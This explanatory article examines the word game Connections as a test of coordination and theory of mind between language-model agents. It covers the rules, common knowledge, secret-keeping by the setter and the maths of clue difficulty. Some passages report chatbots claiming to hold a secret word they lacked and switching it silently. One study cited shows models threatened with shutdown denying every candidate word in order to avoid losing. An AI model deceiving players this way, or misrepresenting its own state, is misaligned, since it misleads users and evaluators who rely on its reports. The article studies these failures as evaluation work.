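# Word-guessing games between language-model agents as a test of coordination

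## The game and the ideas it is meant to test

Connections is a word-guessing game for three or more players. It is different from the newspaper puzzle of the same name, in which a solver sorts sixteen words into groups. One player, the setter, thinks of a secret word and announces its first letter. The others, the guessers, give each other clues, and they earn another letter each time one guesser understands another's clue before the setter does. In *Improvisational Games as a Benchmark for Social Intelligence of AI Agents*, Parikh and Ghosal (2026) proposed the game as a test for agents built on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They thought nobody could play it well without some grasp of what the other players know.

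The rules, in order of play:

1. The setter chooses a secret word and tells everyone its first letter.
2. One guesser becomes the clue-giver, silently picks a target word that starts with the revealed letters, and gives a clue to it aloud. The target word need not be the secret word, and early in the game it seldom is.
3. The setter and each of the clue-giver's partners, meaning the other guessers, get one guess at the target word.
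4. If the setter names it, that is a block and no letter follows. If a partner names it and the setter does not, that is a reveal, and the setter gives the next letter of the secret word. If neither names it, that is a miss.
5. Every later target word must start with all the letters revealed so far.
6. The setter may not block the secret word itself. The guessers win when a clue-giver has that word in mind and a partner names it. If they run out of clues first (Parikh and Ghosal suggest a limit of around 50), the setter wins.

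In Parikh and Ghosal's worked example, the setter has chosen "catamaran" and announces C. Player 1 tries the clue "Garfield like?" and the setter replies that it is not a cat, which is a block. Player 2 then asks for something that causes a pause in a sentence. Both guessers say "comma" and the setter has no answer, so the setter has to give up the letter A, which is a reveal. The next clue is a language in Western Europe. Player 1 is thinking of Catalan, but Player 2 says "Castilian". This is a miss even though Castilian fits the clue and starts with C-A, because it is not the word Player 1 had in mind. The guessers recover with "carpet", "caterpillar" and "catalyst", which bring out T, A and M, and the clue "Type of boat" finishes the game.

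During a round, only the setter knows the secret word, and only the clue-giver knows the target word. The revealed letters and the clues are public. Most of the difficulty comes from the guessers having no private channel. The clue-giver and a fellow guesser try to say the same word, while the setter hears the same clue and tries to spoil the attempt by saying the word too. The clue-giver therefore needs a clue that means more to the other guesser than to the setter.

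### Where the game comes from

Parikh and Ghosal describe Connections as a popular oral game with many variants and no clear origin. It closely resembles a game called Contact. Dartmouth College's *Contact* (2017), an entry in a student folklore archive, records the rules from a student who played it on a hiking trip along the Appalachian Trail. A "word creator" gives the first letter of a secret word, and the guessers offer clues to words that start with it. When two guessers say the same word together, the word creator must reveal more of the secret word. A blog post, *The game of "Contact"* (2021), gives nearly the same rules, with "diamond" as the secret word. Parikh and Ghosal never mention Contact, so the link between the games rests only on their similar rules.

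Contact is a relative of Botticelli, in which a player thinks of a famous person and gives the initial. The others describe somebody else with that initial, and if the first player cannot work out who it is, the others earn a direct yes-or-no question. Stumping the player who holds the secret is enough in the usual form of Botticelli, but in Connections a partner has to get the clue, so one that stumps everybody earns nothing. Hangman also reveals a hidden word letter by letter, but its guessers call out letters and do not have to understand one another. Among published board games, Codenames and Decrypto are closer, since their players give short clues to teammates.

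Contact players have settled two points of their rules differently from Parikh and Ghosal, and both matter once the game becomes a test.

One difference is what counts as a block. *Contact Rules*, the rule sheet for an edition from the makers of Cards Against Humanity, lets the setter block with any valid answer. For example, "corgi" blocks the clue "a small dog" even if the clue-giver meant "chihuahua". In Parikh and Ghosal's version, the setter has to name the target word itself. In one of their sample games, the clue was "Sword-shaped leaves" and the setter answered "xiphoid", which does mean sword-shaped. The partner said "xiphophyllous", which matched the target, and the guessers got their letter. Under *Contact Rules*, the setter would have had a decent case for a block. The stricter rule also changes the setter's task from finding any word that fits the clue, which takes vocabulary,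 to finding the clue-giver's word, which is the same problem the partner faces.

The sources also disagree about private clues, which rely on knowledge the setter lacks. *Contact Rules* treats them as cheating, so "What I ate for lunch today" is not allowed if the setter was not at lunch. *on contact part 1*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, is more tolerant of inside jokes but rules out a numbered list of words that the guessers agreed on the day before. Parikh and Ghosal consider private clues among the most effective, and give the example "Sport I played in high school" when the revealed letter is B. A friend of the clue-giver knows that the answer is badminton, while a setter who does not will probably guess baseball or basketball. That seems a fair use of social knowledge. A numbered list is different because two guessers who had one could win every round without any insight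 into other people.

### Knowing, and knowing that others know

Players coordinate when their choices fit together and each choice would fail otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the standard example, from the economist Thomas Schelling, of a couple who lose each other in a department store and have no agreed place to meet. No floor is right in itself, so each has to predict where the other will go while the other tries to do the same. The Catalan and Castilian miss is a failure to coordinate in this sense. Schelling's couple have a pure coordination problem because they want exactly the same outcome, whereas the guessers also have to deal with an eavesdropper.

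Knowledge that they both have would help them, and philosophers distinguish kinds of it that everyday speech does not. Shared knowledge ("mutual knowledge" in the encyclopedia) is something each player knows, whether or not they know that the others know it. For example, if both guessers know what a catalyst does but neither has any idea whether the other took chemistry, what a catalyst does is shared knowledge between them, but a cautious clue-giver might still never use it.

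Common knowledge is a much stronger condition than shared knowledge. If E(A) means "every player knows A", then A is shared knowledge when E(A) is true, and common knowledge when E(A), E(E(A)), E(E(E(A))) and so on without end are all true. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969). In Connections, the revealed letters are common knowledge because the setter says them aloud to all the guessers. If the setter whispered "C" to each guesser separately, every guesser would know the letter, but none would know that the others did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) makes the same contrast with e-mail: two people who get separate messages both know the news without knowing that the other does, while one message addressed to both makes it common knowledge.

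An endless chain of knowing seems too long for any mind to hold, so Lewis started from a public event, which he called a basis. *Using Language* (Clark, 1996) gives three conditions for a basis: everyone must have the information that the event took place, the event must indicate to everyone that everyone has that information, and it must indicate the fact in question. The setter's announcement meets all three because each player heard it, each could tell that the others had heard it, and it gave the letter. If the players also know that they reason alike, the whole chain follows without anyone having to think through each link. For software agents, the equivalent would be a transcript sent to every player, provided each player knows that the others receive it.

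Parikh and Ghosal use the term more loosely. A good clue, they write, aims at vocabulary that is common knowledge among the guessers and unknown to the setter. But their formula takes every word that at least one guesser knows and then strikes out the words that the setter knows. A word known only to the clue-giver would pass, and no partner could ever name it. The clue-giver needs a word that some partner knows too, and some reason to think so. (Nor does the setter have to be ignorant of the word. Setters know what a comma is.)

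That "reason to think so" depends on common ground, the information that the parties to a conversation take each other to share and rely on when they speak. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, starts from a simple picture in which common ground consists of common beliefs, which have the same layers as common knowledge but may be false. A speaker then presupposes whatever he or she believes to be common belief, and can be wrong about it. The player who said "Garfield like?" presupposed that everyone at the table had heard of the cartoon cat. The clue would have failed with a partner who had not, however sensible it seemed to the player who gave it.

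Clark distinguishes two sources of common ground. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same group, such as a profession, a country or the fans of a sport. Personal common ground comes from experiences people have had together. "Speeds a chemical reaction" relies on the communal kind, so anyone who remembers school chemistry will get it, probably including the setter. The badminton clue relies on the personal kind. Communal ground can also shut the setter out, but only if the setter is outside the group. For example, two eye doctors playing against a plumber would have plenty of safe clues.

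Theory of mind is the ability to represent what another agent knows, believes or intends, and to use that representation. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because attributing them to others makes it possible to predict behaviour. In their first experiment, a chimpanzee named Sarah watched videotapes of a person struggling with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach, and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials.

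Premack and Woodruff's list of other explanations for Sarah's choices is more useful here. She might have picked whatever completed a familiar sequence, without thinking about the person's mind. Or she might have picked what she would have done herself, which they called empathy. They proposed to test for empathy by changing the actor. If her choices depended on who the actor was, empathy could not fully explain them.

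All of this applies to Connections. A partner can get from "speeds a chemical reaction" to "catalyst" by association alone, as a crossword solver would. A single game may not show why a clue-giver drops the Garfield clue. The clue-giver may be using theory of mind, knowing that this particular setter loves cartoons, or something closer to empathy, assuming that the clue would be easy for anyone like themselves.

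### Why a game, and what its proposers claim

Many tests of theory of mind, first for children and later for language models, consist of a short story followed by a question. In the best known, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. One problem with giving this test to a language model is that its training text may well contain the story and many retellings. The question also makes it obvious that someone's belief matters, and the model never has to act on its answer, so it could pass and still give useless clues in a word-guessing game.

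The case for interactive tests goes beyond theory of mind. In *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation*, Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025) compare the two usual ways of testing language models. Fixed questions with reference answers let researchers control what they measure but involve no interaction. Public sites where users chat with two models and vote for the better one are interactive but give researchers little control. Games between models offer some of both. In Taboo, one of the games in their collection, a player must get a partner to say "ugly" without using that word or a few related ones. If the partner says "eyesore", the player has to work out what went wrong and try another clue. The partner's guess shows whether the clue worked, so nobody has to write a reference answer in advance. Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues also cite a comparison by Momentè and colleagues, who found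 that games distinguished more finely between models than the other tests did, and who recommended using games alongside fixed test sets.

Parikh and Ghosal's claim for Connections depends on an opponent listening in, which Taboo does not have. A clue has to be easy enough for a partner to get but tricky enough for the setter to miss, so a large vocabulary is not enough, and the clue-giver must also judge what each of them knows. They illustrate this with an episode of the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* in which Sheldon, a brilliant physicist, loses at Pictionary because only he can understand his drawings. They add that a socially intelligent player should improve over many turns by noticing, for example, who is good on television shows and who on medical terms, and choosing clues to suit.

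People seem able to estimate how widely something is known. Clark describes a study in which Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss showed Columbia University students pictures of fifteen public figures and asked how many of their fellow students could identify each one. The estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual numbers. Woody Allen could be named by 93 percent of the students, and the financier Carl Icahn by 7 percent. But the students also relied on their own knowledge. Those who could name the general Alexander Haig thought he was much better known than the other students did.

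For a person, then, "would I get this clue?" is a decent first guess about somebody else, with a known bias. For a language model whose partner is a copy of itself, it should be a much better guess, and the copy in the setter's seat would make it just as good for the setter. A score therefore means little until one knows who is playing, and researchers have terms for the possible arrangements:

- Self-play is a match in which copies of one model take all the roles.
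- Cross-play is a match that pairs different models, or models and people.
- Zero-shot coordination is success with an independently developed partner, with no earlier practice or agreement.

The terms come from work on agents that learn games by trial and error. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) explains that agents that train together often settle on arbitrary conventions that are useless with other partners. To address this problem, Hu and colleagues, in *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), trained agents that could play the cooperative card game Hanabi with unfamiliar AI partners and with people. Copies of one language model have the advantage of shared conventions without training together, since they start with the same vocabulary and associations.

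Parikh and Ghosal's own trial was self-play, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the setter and both guessers. This fits poorly with their argument that when all the players are alike, finding the best word and clue is a mathematical function. The social skill they want to measure is needed when players differ and have to find out how they differ.

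## Making the setter keep its secret word

A person who sets a game of Connections picks a word and remembers it until the end. A chat model in the same role may say it has picked a word when none is stored anywhere in the system. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, asked three commercial chatbots to host Hangman. Google's Gemini 3, which displayed summaries of its hidden reasoning, settled on "galaxy" on the first turn. When the user then asked whether there was an A, it answered no, because its reasoning now had "jungle" as the secret word. The user could not have noticed the change, since both words have six letters and the board showed only six blanks. ChatGPT and Claude also played as if they had a word, and all three chatbots admitted that they had no stored word only when the researchers pressed them.

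### Where a word could be kept

For each reply, the software gives a language model the conversation so far, and the model continues it. Many models first write reasoning that the user does not see. A model could store the secret word there, but if the software deletes the reasoning, including the word, after each reply, the model has to reconstruct one from the public transcript.

*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) examines the other places where a secret might survive. The model's weights are the same for every user and do not change during a conversation. The chip caches intermediate calculations, but the model computes these from the text alone, so a word it never wrote down leaves no trace in them. Long-term memory features store facts about the user, and the user can read them.

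Whether a model keeps its hidden reasoning between turns now depends on the model and its settings. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini lost theirs after each turn, according to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025). OpenAI has since added a setting that carries reasoning over from earlier turns on models that support it. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and later models in both lines keep all their reasoning by default, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*. Sonnet 4.5, the model in the Hangman demonstration, keeps only the reasoning from the current turn.

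Keeping the setter's reasoning between turns helps only if that reasoning includes the secret word. Many Claude models can skip reasoning when a request is easy, and they may do so when asked to think of a word.

### Why the transcript is not enough

Baldelli and colleagues proved that no public-only agent can guarantee both of the properties a good Hangman host needs. A public-only agent is one whose replies depend only on the public conversation, the latest message, and possibly chance. The first property, which they call hidden-state consistency, is that every reply must be the one the rules require for a single fixed secret. The second, which they call public underdetermination, is that the public conversation must still fit at least two words until the rules determine the secret.

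A dictionary with only two words in it, "cat" and "cut", is enough to show why. Suppose the board reads C, blank, T.

1. Both words fit everything that has happened so far.
2. The guesser asks for an A. The rules demand "yes, second letter" if the secret is "cat" and "no" if it is "cut".
3. The agent's input is the same in both cases: the same board, the same history and the same question.
4. Its probability of answering yes, call it *q*, is therefore also the same in both cases. Correct play requires *q* = 1 for "cat" and *q* = 0 for "cut", and no number is both.

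Flipping a coin does not help the setter, because it will be wrong half the time whichever word it was supposed to have. The setter could write its secret word, such as "cat", into the conversation and read it back later, but then the guesser could read it too.

The proof establishes a little less than the theorem's wording suggests. It shows that the agent must be inconsistent for at least one of the secrets it might have picked. An agent that played "planet" in every game would be consistent without any memory, and nobody could tell from one transcript. Kocakir and Ugurdag describe a cleverer exception, an agent that on every turn picks at random one of the secrets that still fit and answers for that one. Asked for an A, it says yes half the time, and the board becomes CAT, which fits all its earlier answers. In their simulations of Bulls-and-Cows, a game of guessing a five-digit number,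 guessers needed 5.92 guesses on average against this agent, the same as against a host with a number chosen in advance.

So an agent can lack a secret without ever contradicting itself, provided it checks each answer against all the earlier ones. Real models are bad at this. In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls-and-Cows against ChatGPT Voice. The host in this game scores each guess by how many digits are right and how many of those are in the right place. In every game, ChatGPT claimed to have a number and had contradicted itself by the seventh turn. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the guesser tried it, ChatGPT replied that two digits were correct. Five games on one account is a small sample.

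### Forking the conversation

Baldelli and colleagues copied the conversation to test whether the host had a secret word, even when its answers looked fine. A simple program guessed letters for four turns, and the researchers then split the game into branches with identical histories. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of five others, they asked a yes-or-no question about one candidate: the revealed word or one of four others that fitted the board equally well. To pass, the model had to confirm the revealed word, reject the other four, and not have revealed the word earlier. Because the model couldn't see its answers in other branches, a model without a word would have to improvise the same one each time.

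They ran 50 games in each condition with four open-weight models (two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and two of Alibaba's Qwen3). The plain models lost their hidden reasoning after every turn. This is realistic for GPT-OSS, since OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) tells developers to drop the reasoning once the model has given its final answer. The table gives the percentage of Hangman games that each set-up passed.

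| Set-up | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Retrieval memory (range of four systems) | 0–6 | 6–14 | 2–6 | 2–8 |
| All hidden reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Private working memory, model decides when to update it | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |
| Private working memory, updated every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

Retrieval memories are add-ons that save notes about a conversation and look up the relevant ones later. They failed because they saved what the players had said to each other, which never included the secret word. One of them, Mem0, had noted that the user wanted to guess the letter H and that the game had six lives. Private working memory is text that an agent writes for itself, keeps from turn to turn and does not show to the other players. In one game it contained the word "puzzle", the number of lives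 remaining and the letters guessed so far.

The last two rows of the table matter most to anyone building a setter. In both, the model updates its note by replacing the whole thing. Qwen3 32B passed 12 percent of games when it had to decide when to update the note, and 92 percent when the software made it do so every turn. Keeping all the hidden reasoning also worked, and for the smallest model it worked better, but it took about ten times as much text.

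Baldelli and colleagues sorted the failures into four types:

- Leakage: the model gives the word away in the public conversation before anyone asks for it.
- Over-confirmation: it confirms the word it revealed and at least one other.
- State substitution: it denies the word it revealed and confirms a different one.
- All denial: it denies every candidate, including the word it revealed.

GPT-OSS 120B mostly over-confirmed in Hangman, while the 20B model tended to deny everything. Pass rates barely depended on when the researchers forked the game. With forks after two, four, six or eight turns, plain GPT-OSS 120B passed 8 to 18 percent of games, and the version with an always-updated memory passed 96 to 98 percent.

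Private working memory does not stop a model from revealing its secret, though. In a second task, the models played patients with a hidden illness. Qwen3 32B never scored above 20 percent with any type of private working memory, and it had a strong tendency to reveal the diagnosis.

All denial is the type that looks most like cheating. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) forked games of 20 Questions in a similar way and counted a denial of every candidate as deception. That reading is easier to support there than in Hangman, because the models had to restate the chosen object in every output and so could not have forgotten it. In neutral games, none of the three models denied everything. When the instructions threatened the model with shutdown if it lost, Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 27 percent of games and Qwen3 235B in 42 percent. A Connections setter that denies its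 word might therefore have forgotten it or might be trying to avoid losing, and there is no way to know which without a record of the word.

### Three ways to build the setter

The setter relies on memory less in Connections than in Hangman. The secret word matters when the setter gives the next letter, when it must avoid blocking the secret, and when someone decides whether the guessers have won. To guess a clue-giver's target word, the setter needs only the clue and the letters already shown. A developer can therefore keep the secret outside the model and use the model only for guessing.

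In the simplest design, an ordinary program stores the word, hands out the letters and checks for a win, while the model playing the setter only tries to answer clues. Parikh and Ghosal seem to have done something close to this. One of their prompts tells the setter to output only a single word, and their game log compares each successful guess with that word. When their setter answered "xenophobia", which was the secret, it could no longer block, according to the log. The word cannot change during the game, so the guessers cannot fail because the setter forgot it. But the game no longer tests whether a model can keep a secret or plan around one.

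The developer still has to decide whether the setter model sees the word. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, give a reason to hide it. They gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a short story. A second model then read two stories and picked the one that went with a given secret. It was right up to 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, although the word never appeared. One model with the secret "violin" wrote about an elegant stringed instrument. Very short jokes did not reveal the secret, and a setter's replies are even shorter, so the guessers would probably learn little from them. A subtler risk is that seeing the word could bias the setter's own guesses. A model with "catamaran" in its prompt might favour or avoid boats when it answers an unrelated clue. The program can prevent this by withholding the word from the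 setter and cancelling any block that names it.

In the second design, the model chooses the word, writes it down in private working memory and gives the letters itself. This is closer to what a human setter does, and it is the right choice for testing whether a model can fill the role. But the smallest model in the Hangman experiment failed about one game in four even with its best private working memory, and a single wrong letter can ruin a game of Connections, because every later target word has to start with that letter. The developer also has to keep the setter's notes out of the text the guessers receive, which is easy to get wrong when copies of one model play every role from a shared log.

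A program can also play the setter outright, looking up each clue in a dictionary or a table of word associations and answering with the best match. Every pair of guessers then faces the same opponent, and researchers can repeat a match as often as they like. But the program has nothing like a person's knowledge, so guessers could beat it with a pun or a reference to last year's films. Winning that way would be weak evidence that they can judge what another player knows.

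For a study of how well guessers coordinate, the first design with the word hidden from the setter model looks like the best compromise. A language model still reads the clues, but it no longer does the part of the setter's job that is unrelated to them.

### Checking that the word held

If a program stores the word, a log entry made before the first letter goes out is enough for the researchers to confirm that the word didn't change. Outsiders may want more proof, and Kocakir and Ugurdag propose a standard cryptographic method for them. Before play starts, the program joins the secret to a long random string and publishes a hash, or fingerprint, of the two. At the end it releases both, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that it matches. Word lists are short, so without the random string a guesser could compute the hash of every word in the dictionary and look for the match.

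A setter with private working memory needs closer monitoring. The researchers can read its notes after every turn to see whether the word has changed, and can compare the word it names at the end with the letters it gave. The comparison alone is a much weaker check in Connections than in Bulls-and-Cows, where five scored guesses usually leave only one possible number. A setter with no word could announce C, then A, then T, and hundreds of words would still fit. It would fail only if its letters began no word, or if it named a word it had already ruled out.

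Forking is therefore the better check. After three or four reveals, the researchers would copy the game, ask for the word in one branch, and ask in the others about words that start with the revealed letters and that nobody has named yet. They should also compare the setter's words across games, because a model that chooses "planet" every time will pass every fork even if it has no memory.

### Choosing the word

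When Baldelli and colleagues tallied the words their models revealed in Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B revealed "planet" most often and had the narrowest range of any model they tested. The 20B model's favourite was "python", and the two Qwen3 models favoured "elephant" and "apple". The models presumably made up some of these words when asked to reveal them, since a plain model had no stored word. Models from different companies also share favourites. When Holtzman and West asked five models for lists of fifteen words each, "telescope", "freedom" and "nostalgia" each appeared on at least three lists.

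When the setter and guessers in Connections are copies of one model, a predictable secret word can give the guessers a win, because a guesser looking for a word that starts with K may well think of the same one as the setter did. Parikh and Ghosal asked their setter for a "totally random word", and in one game it chose "kaleidoscope". The setter blocked seven of the first eight clues, but the guessers found the word on the ninth with only the K showing. This may have been luck, but a shared preference for the word would produce the same result.

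The remedy is to have a program draw the word at random from a list. Holtzman and West did this for one of their word sets, taking nouns from the middle ranks of a frequency list of American English, and got words such as "judge", "bullet" and "ice". A list for Connections should also leave out very short words like "ice", because the game would be nearly over after two reveals, and words whose first three letters no other word shares, because the guessers would have no other target words to work with. Using the same words for every team also stops one team from looking better because it drew easier ones.

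### Letting the setter change its word

Some people play Connections without writing the secret word down, and let the setter switch to another word that fits the game so far. Parikh and Ghosal give the example of a setter who has "catamaran" in mind and has shown C-A-T-A. The next letter, M, would leave few words besides "catamaran", which the setter is not allowed to block. If the setter switches to "cataclysm", the next letter is C, and "catacomb" is also still possible. Parikh and Ghosal tried letting the model switch words this way, with limited success, which they attribute to its unreliable recall of the game history.

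This failure differs from the one in Hangman. A switching setter needs only the letters shown and the words already named, and both are in the public transcript. The impossibility theorem does not rule this out, because the setter no longer has to keep one fixed word. But it has to check every move against the whole history, and small lapses add up over a game. In Kocakir and Ugurdag's simulation of Bulls-and-Cows, a host that was consistent with the history on 95 percent of turns still contradicted itself in 12 percent of games.

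A program can do the checking without lapses. The Hangman version of the trick, Evil Hangman, is a common programming-course exercise. In a short example from Barbay and Subercaseaux's *The Computational Complexity of Evil Hangman* (2020), the board shows a blank followed by U-N. The guesser tries R, P and S in turn, while the setter switches from "run" to "pun" to "sun" to "fun" and wins. The usual program is greedy, giving whichever answer leaves the largest number of possible words. Barbay and Subercaseaux proved that this strategy can do arbitrarily worse than the best one, and that finding the best one is computationally hard. Their proofs concern Hangman, where one letter can appear in several places, and do not carry over directly to a game that reveals letters from left to right.

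In Connections, a greedy setter would count the unused words that fit each possible next letter and choose the letter with the most. After C-A-T-A, it would probably choose L, for "catalogue", "catalysis" and related words, over the C in "cataclysm".

A setter that can change its secret word is a much tougher opponent. In Bulls-and-Cows, a host whose answers always left the most candidate numbers made games 41 percent longer. In Connections, the setter could also get around the ban on blocking the secret word. If a clue pointed to "catamaran", the setter could switch to another word and then block "catamaran" as an ordinary target word. A fair version would let the setter switch only when it gives a letter, before the next clue, and would have the program record the current word each time.

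## Choosing a clue the partner gets and the setter misses

Once the secret word is safely stored, success depends on finding clues that are neither too obvious nor too obscure. Parikh and Ghosal calculated the best difficulty for a clue when every listener is equally likely to get it. Their calculation is sound, but its assumptions fail for copies of one language model, and dropping them changes the recommended difficulty.

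### The chance of a reveal

In a game with *n* guessers, one gives the clue, and the setter and the other *n* − 1 guessers, its partners, try to answer it. Suppose each listener names the target word with the same probability *p*, independently of the others.

1. The setter fails with probability 1 − *p*.
2. The partners all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1).
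3. A reveal requires both, so its probability is (1 − *p*)(1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)).

If *q* = 1 − *p* is the chance that a listener fails, this simplifies to *q* − *q*^*n*. The slope of that curve is zero at *q* = (1/*n*)^(1/(*n* − 1)), so the best value of *p* is 1 − (1/*n*)^(1/(*n* − 1)).

| Guessers | Best *p* (also the chance of a block) | Chance of a reveal | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
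| 2 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.423 | 0.385 | 0.192 |
| 4 | 0.370 | 0.472 | 0.157 |
| 5 | 0.331 | 0.535 | 0.134 |

Vaguer clues suit larger groups because each added partner is another chance for someone to understand, while there is still only one setter. If four partners and the setter each have a one-in-three chance of understanding a clue, the setter will usually miss it, but there is an 80 percent chance that at least one partner will get it.

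The game is much harder for two guessers. Even if they judge every clue perfectly, they need four clues per letter on average, so they would get about twelve letters within Parikh and Ghosal's limit of around 50 clues.

### Listeners who think alike

The setter's and partner's guesses are probably not independent when the same model plays both roles. In one of Parikh and Ghosal's games, the clue for "xylograph" was "Woodblock printing technique", and both answered "xylography". Four clues later, the target was "xenolithic" and both answered "xenolith".

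Let *r* be the correlation between the setter's success and the partner's over many clues. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With two guessers and equal *p*, the chance that both listeners are right is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). Subtracting this from *p*, the partner's overall chance of being right, leaves the chance that only the partner is right:

*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

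When *r* is 1, the chance that the partner gets the clue and the setter misses it is zero, however easy or hard the clue is, because the setter blocks every clue that the partner understands. For any fixed *r* below 1, the best *p* is still one half, so the clue-giver cannot make up for the correlation by adjusting the difficulty.

Some evidence suggests that language models are much more alike than people are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If word guesses were as correlated as those forecast errors, two guessers would get a letter from about one clue in 17 at best, compared with roughly one in five for people. This is only an illustration, because a forecast can be slightly wrong while a word guess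 is either right or wrong. Match logs give a better estimate.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. This suggests that using stronger models, or models from different companies, will not necessarily make a team less predictable to the setter. Shared errors do not directly lower the chance of a reveal, because in Connections two wrong answers make a miss whether or not they match.

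Correlation can also arise between listeners who are nothing like each other, because some clues are easy for everybody. Suppose that both listeners get the same half of the clues nine times in ten and the other half one time in ten. Each is right half the time overall, but they mostly succeed on the same clues, so *r* is 0.64 and the chance of a reveal is 0.09 instead of 0.25. A clue-giver who alternates between very easy and very hard clues can therefore average the ideal 50% success rate with each listener and still get very few letters.

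### Knowing what the setter lacks

The other assumption to drop is that the partner and the setter are equally likely to get the clue. If they differ but are still independent, the chance of a reveal is the partner's hit rate multiplied by the setter's failure rate. Here are four invented clues for a game with two guessers:

| Kind of clue | Partner's hit rate | Setter's hit rate | Reveal | Block | Miss |
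|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious to both | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | under 0.01 |
| Middling for both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Obscure to both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| Familiar to the partner only | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

The last clue is almost three times as likely to earn a letter as the best clue the clue-giver can find by tuning difficulty alone. It is also much safer if the listeners' guesses are correlated. The setter gets it only 10 percent of the time, so even if the partner gets it every time the setter does, 70 percent of such clues still earn a letter. With the middling clue, the chance of earning a letter could be anything from zero to one half, depending on the correlation.

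The badminton clue belongs in the last row if the partner is a school friend and the setter is a stranger. In a bigger group, one such friend is enough. Personal clues get harder to find as more letters are revealed. Parikh and Ghosal point out that "What pet I have" is easy to use when only C is showing, but hardly anyone has a personal clue to a word that starts with C-A-T-A.

### A geometric model of clues

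Parikh and Ghosal also propose a model of what makes a clue easy or hard. It uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from text, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. The closeness of a clue and a word is the dot product of their lists, which is found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Each player has a separate embedding because people connect words differently. "Drinking container" may suggest a cup to one player and a chalice to another.

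A clue fits a target word if the target is among the few words closest to the clue in the clue-giver's embedding, and ideally the closest. The clue must also be neither too close to the target nor too far from it. "Capital of France" is too close to "Paris", so the setter will say "Paris" at once. "A particular animal" is too vague, because each player will think of a different animal.

These bounds capture a clue's difficulty but not how that difficulty differs between listeners. They apply only to the clue-giver's own embedding, and Parikh and Ghosal assume that when a clue and a word are close for one player, they are nearly as close for every other player, including the setter. The model can therefore describe a clue that is moderately difficult for both listeners, but not one that only the partner gets. The badminton clue breaks the assumption, since "Sport I played in high school" is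 close to "badminton" only for people who know the clue-giver's history.

The bounds also fail to prevent near misses. Parikh and Ghosal require rival words to stay below the upper bound, but the target is below it too, so a rival can be closer to the clue than the target is. The partner needs the target to be clearly closer than any rival. The clue "language in Western Europe" suits Castilian about as well as Catalan, and limiting how close each word can be to the clue would not separate them.

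Remote clues depend heavily on shared associations, as an experiment with another game, Decrypto, shows. In Decrypto, a clue-giver and a partner exchange hints about four secret keywords they both know, while an opponent who does not know the keywords listens. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, wrote simple programs that played by comparing word embeddings. When the clue-giver and partner used the same embedding, remote hints made them very hard to beat. When one used GloVe and the other used Word2Vec, and the clue-giver picked from more than 128 hints per keyword, most games ended in misunderstanding. For the keyword "fire", the fiftieth closest hint in GloVe was "oil", which was not among the thousand closest in Word2Vec.

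Remote hints work in Decrypto because the opponent doesn't have the keywords. In Connections, the setter sees the same clue and the same letters as the partner. If the two also share an embedding, a remote clue is as easy for the setter to guess as for the partner.

Parikh and Ghosal's recommended set of target words also needs correcting, because it includes words that only one guesser knows. Suppose the clue-giver knows "comma", "catkin" and "catalysis", the partner knows "comma", "catarrh" and "catalysis", and the setter knows only "comma". Their set contains "catkin", "catarrh" and "catalysis", but only "catalysis" can earn a letter. The corrected set would contain the words that the clue-giver and at least one partner both know, minus those the setter knows.

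When the setter and guessers are copies of one model, both versions of the set are empty, because the setter knows every word the guessers know. Parikh and Ghosal's guessers still won letters from a copy of themselves. Those reveals cannot have come from the guessers having a larger vocabulary, and random variation in the model's answers would be enough to produce some of them.

### Learning about the other players

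Parikh and Ghosal want the clue-giver to find out over many turns who knows what. Their method gives each player a vector, another list of numbers, that represents the topics the player is at home with. The clue-giver favours target words that are close to the guessers' average vector and far from the setter's. In symbols, the probability of choosing word *w* is proportional to

exp(*v*·*g* − *v*·*s*)

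where *v* is the word's embedding, *g* is the guessers' average vector and *s* is the setter's vector.

This formula follows the paper's description, but the printed version labels the first vector as the setter's average instead of the guessers'. With a single setter, the two terms would then cancel and every word would be equally likely, so the label should presumably read "non-setter".

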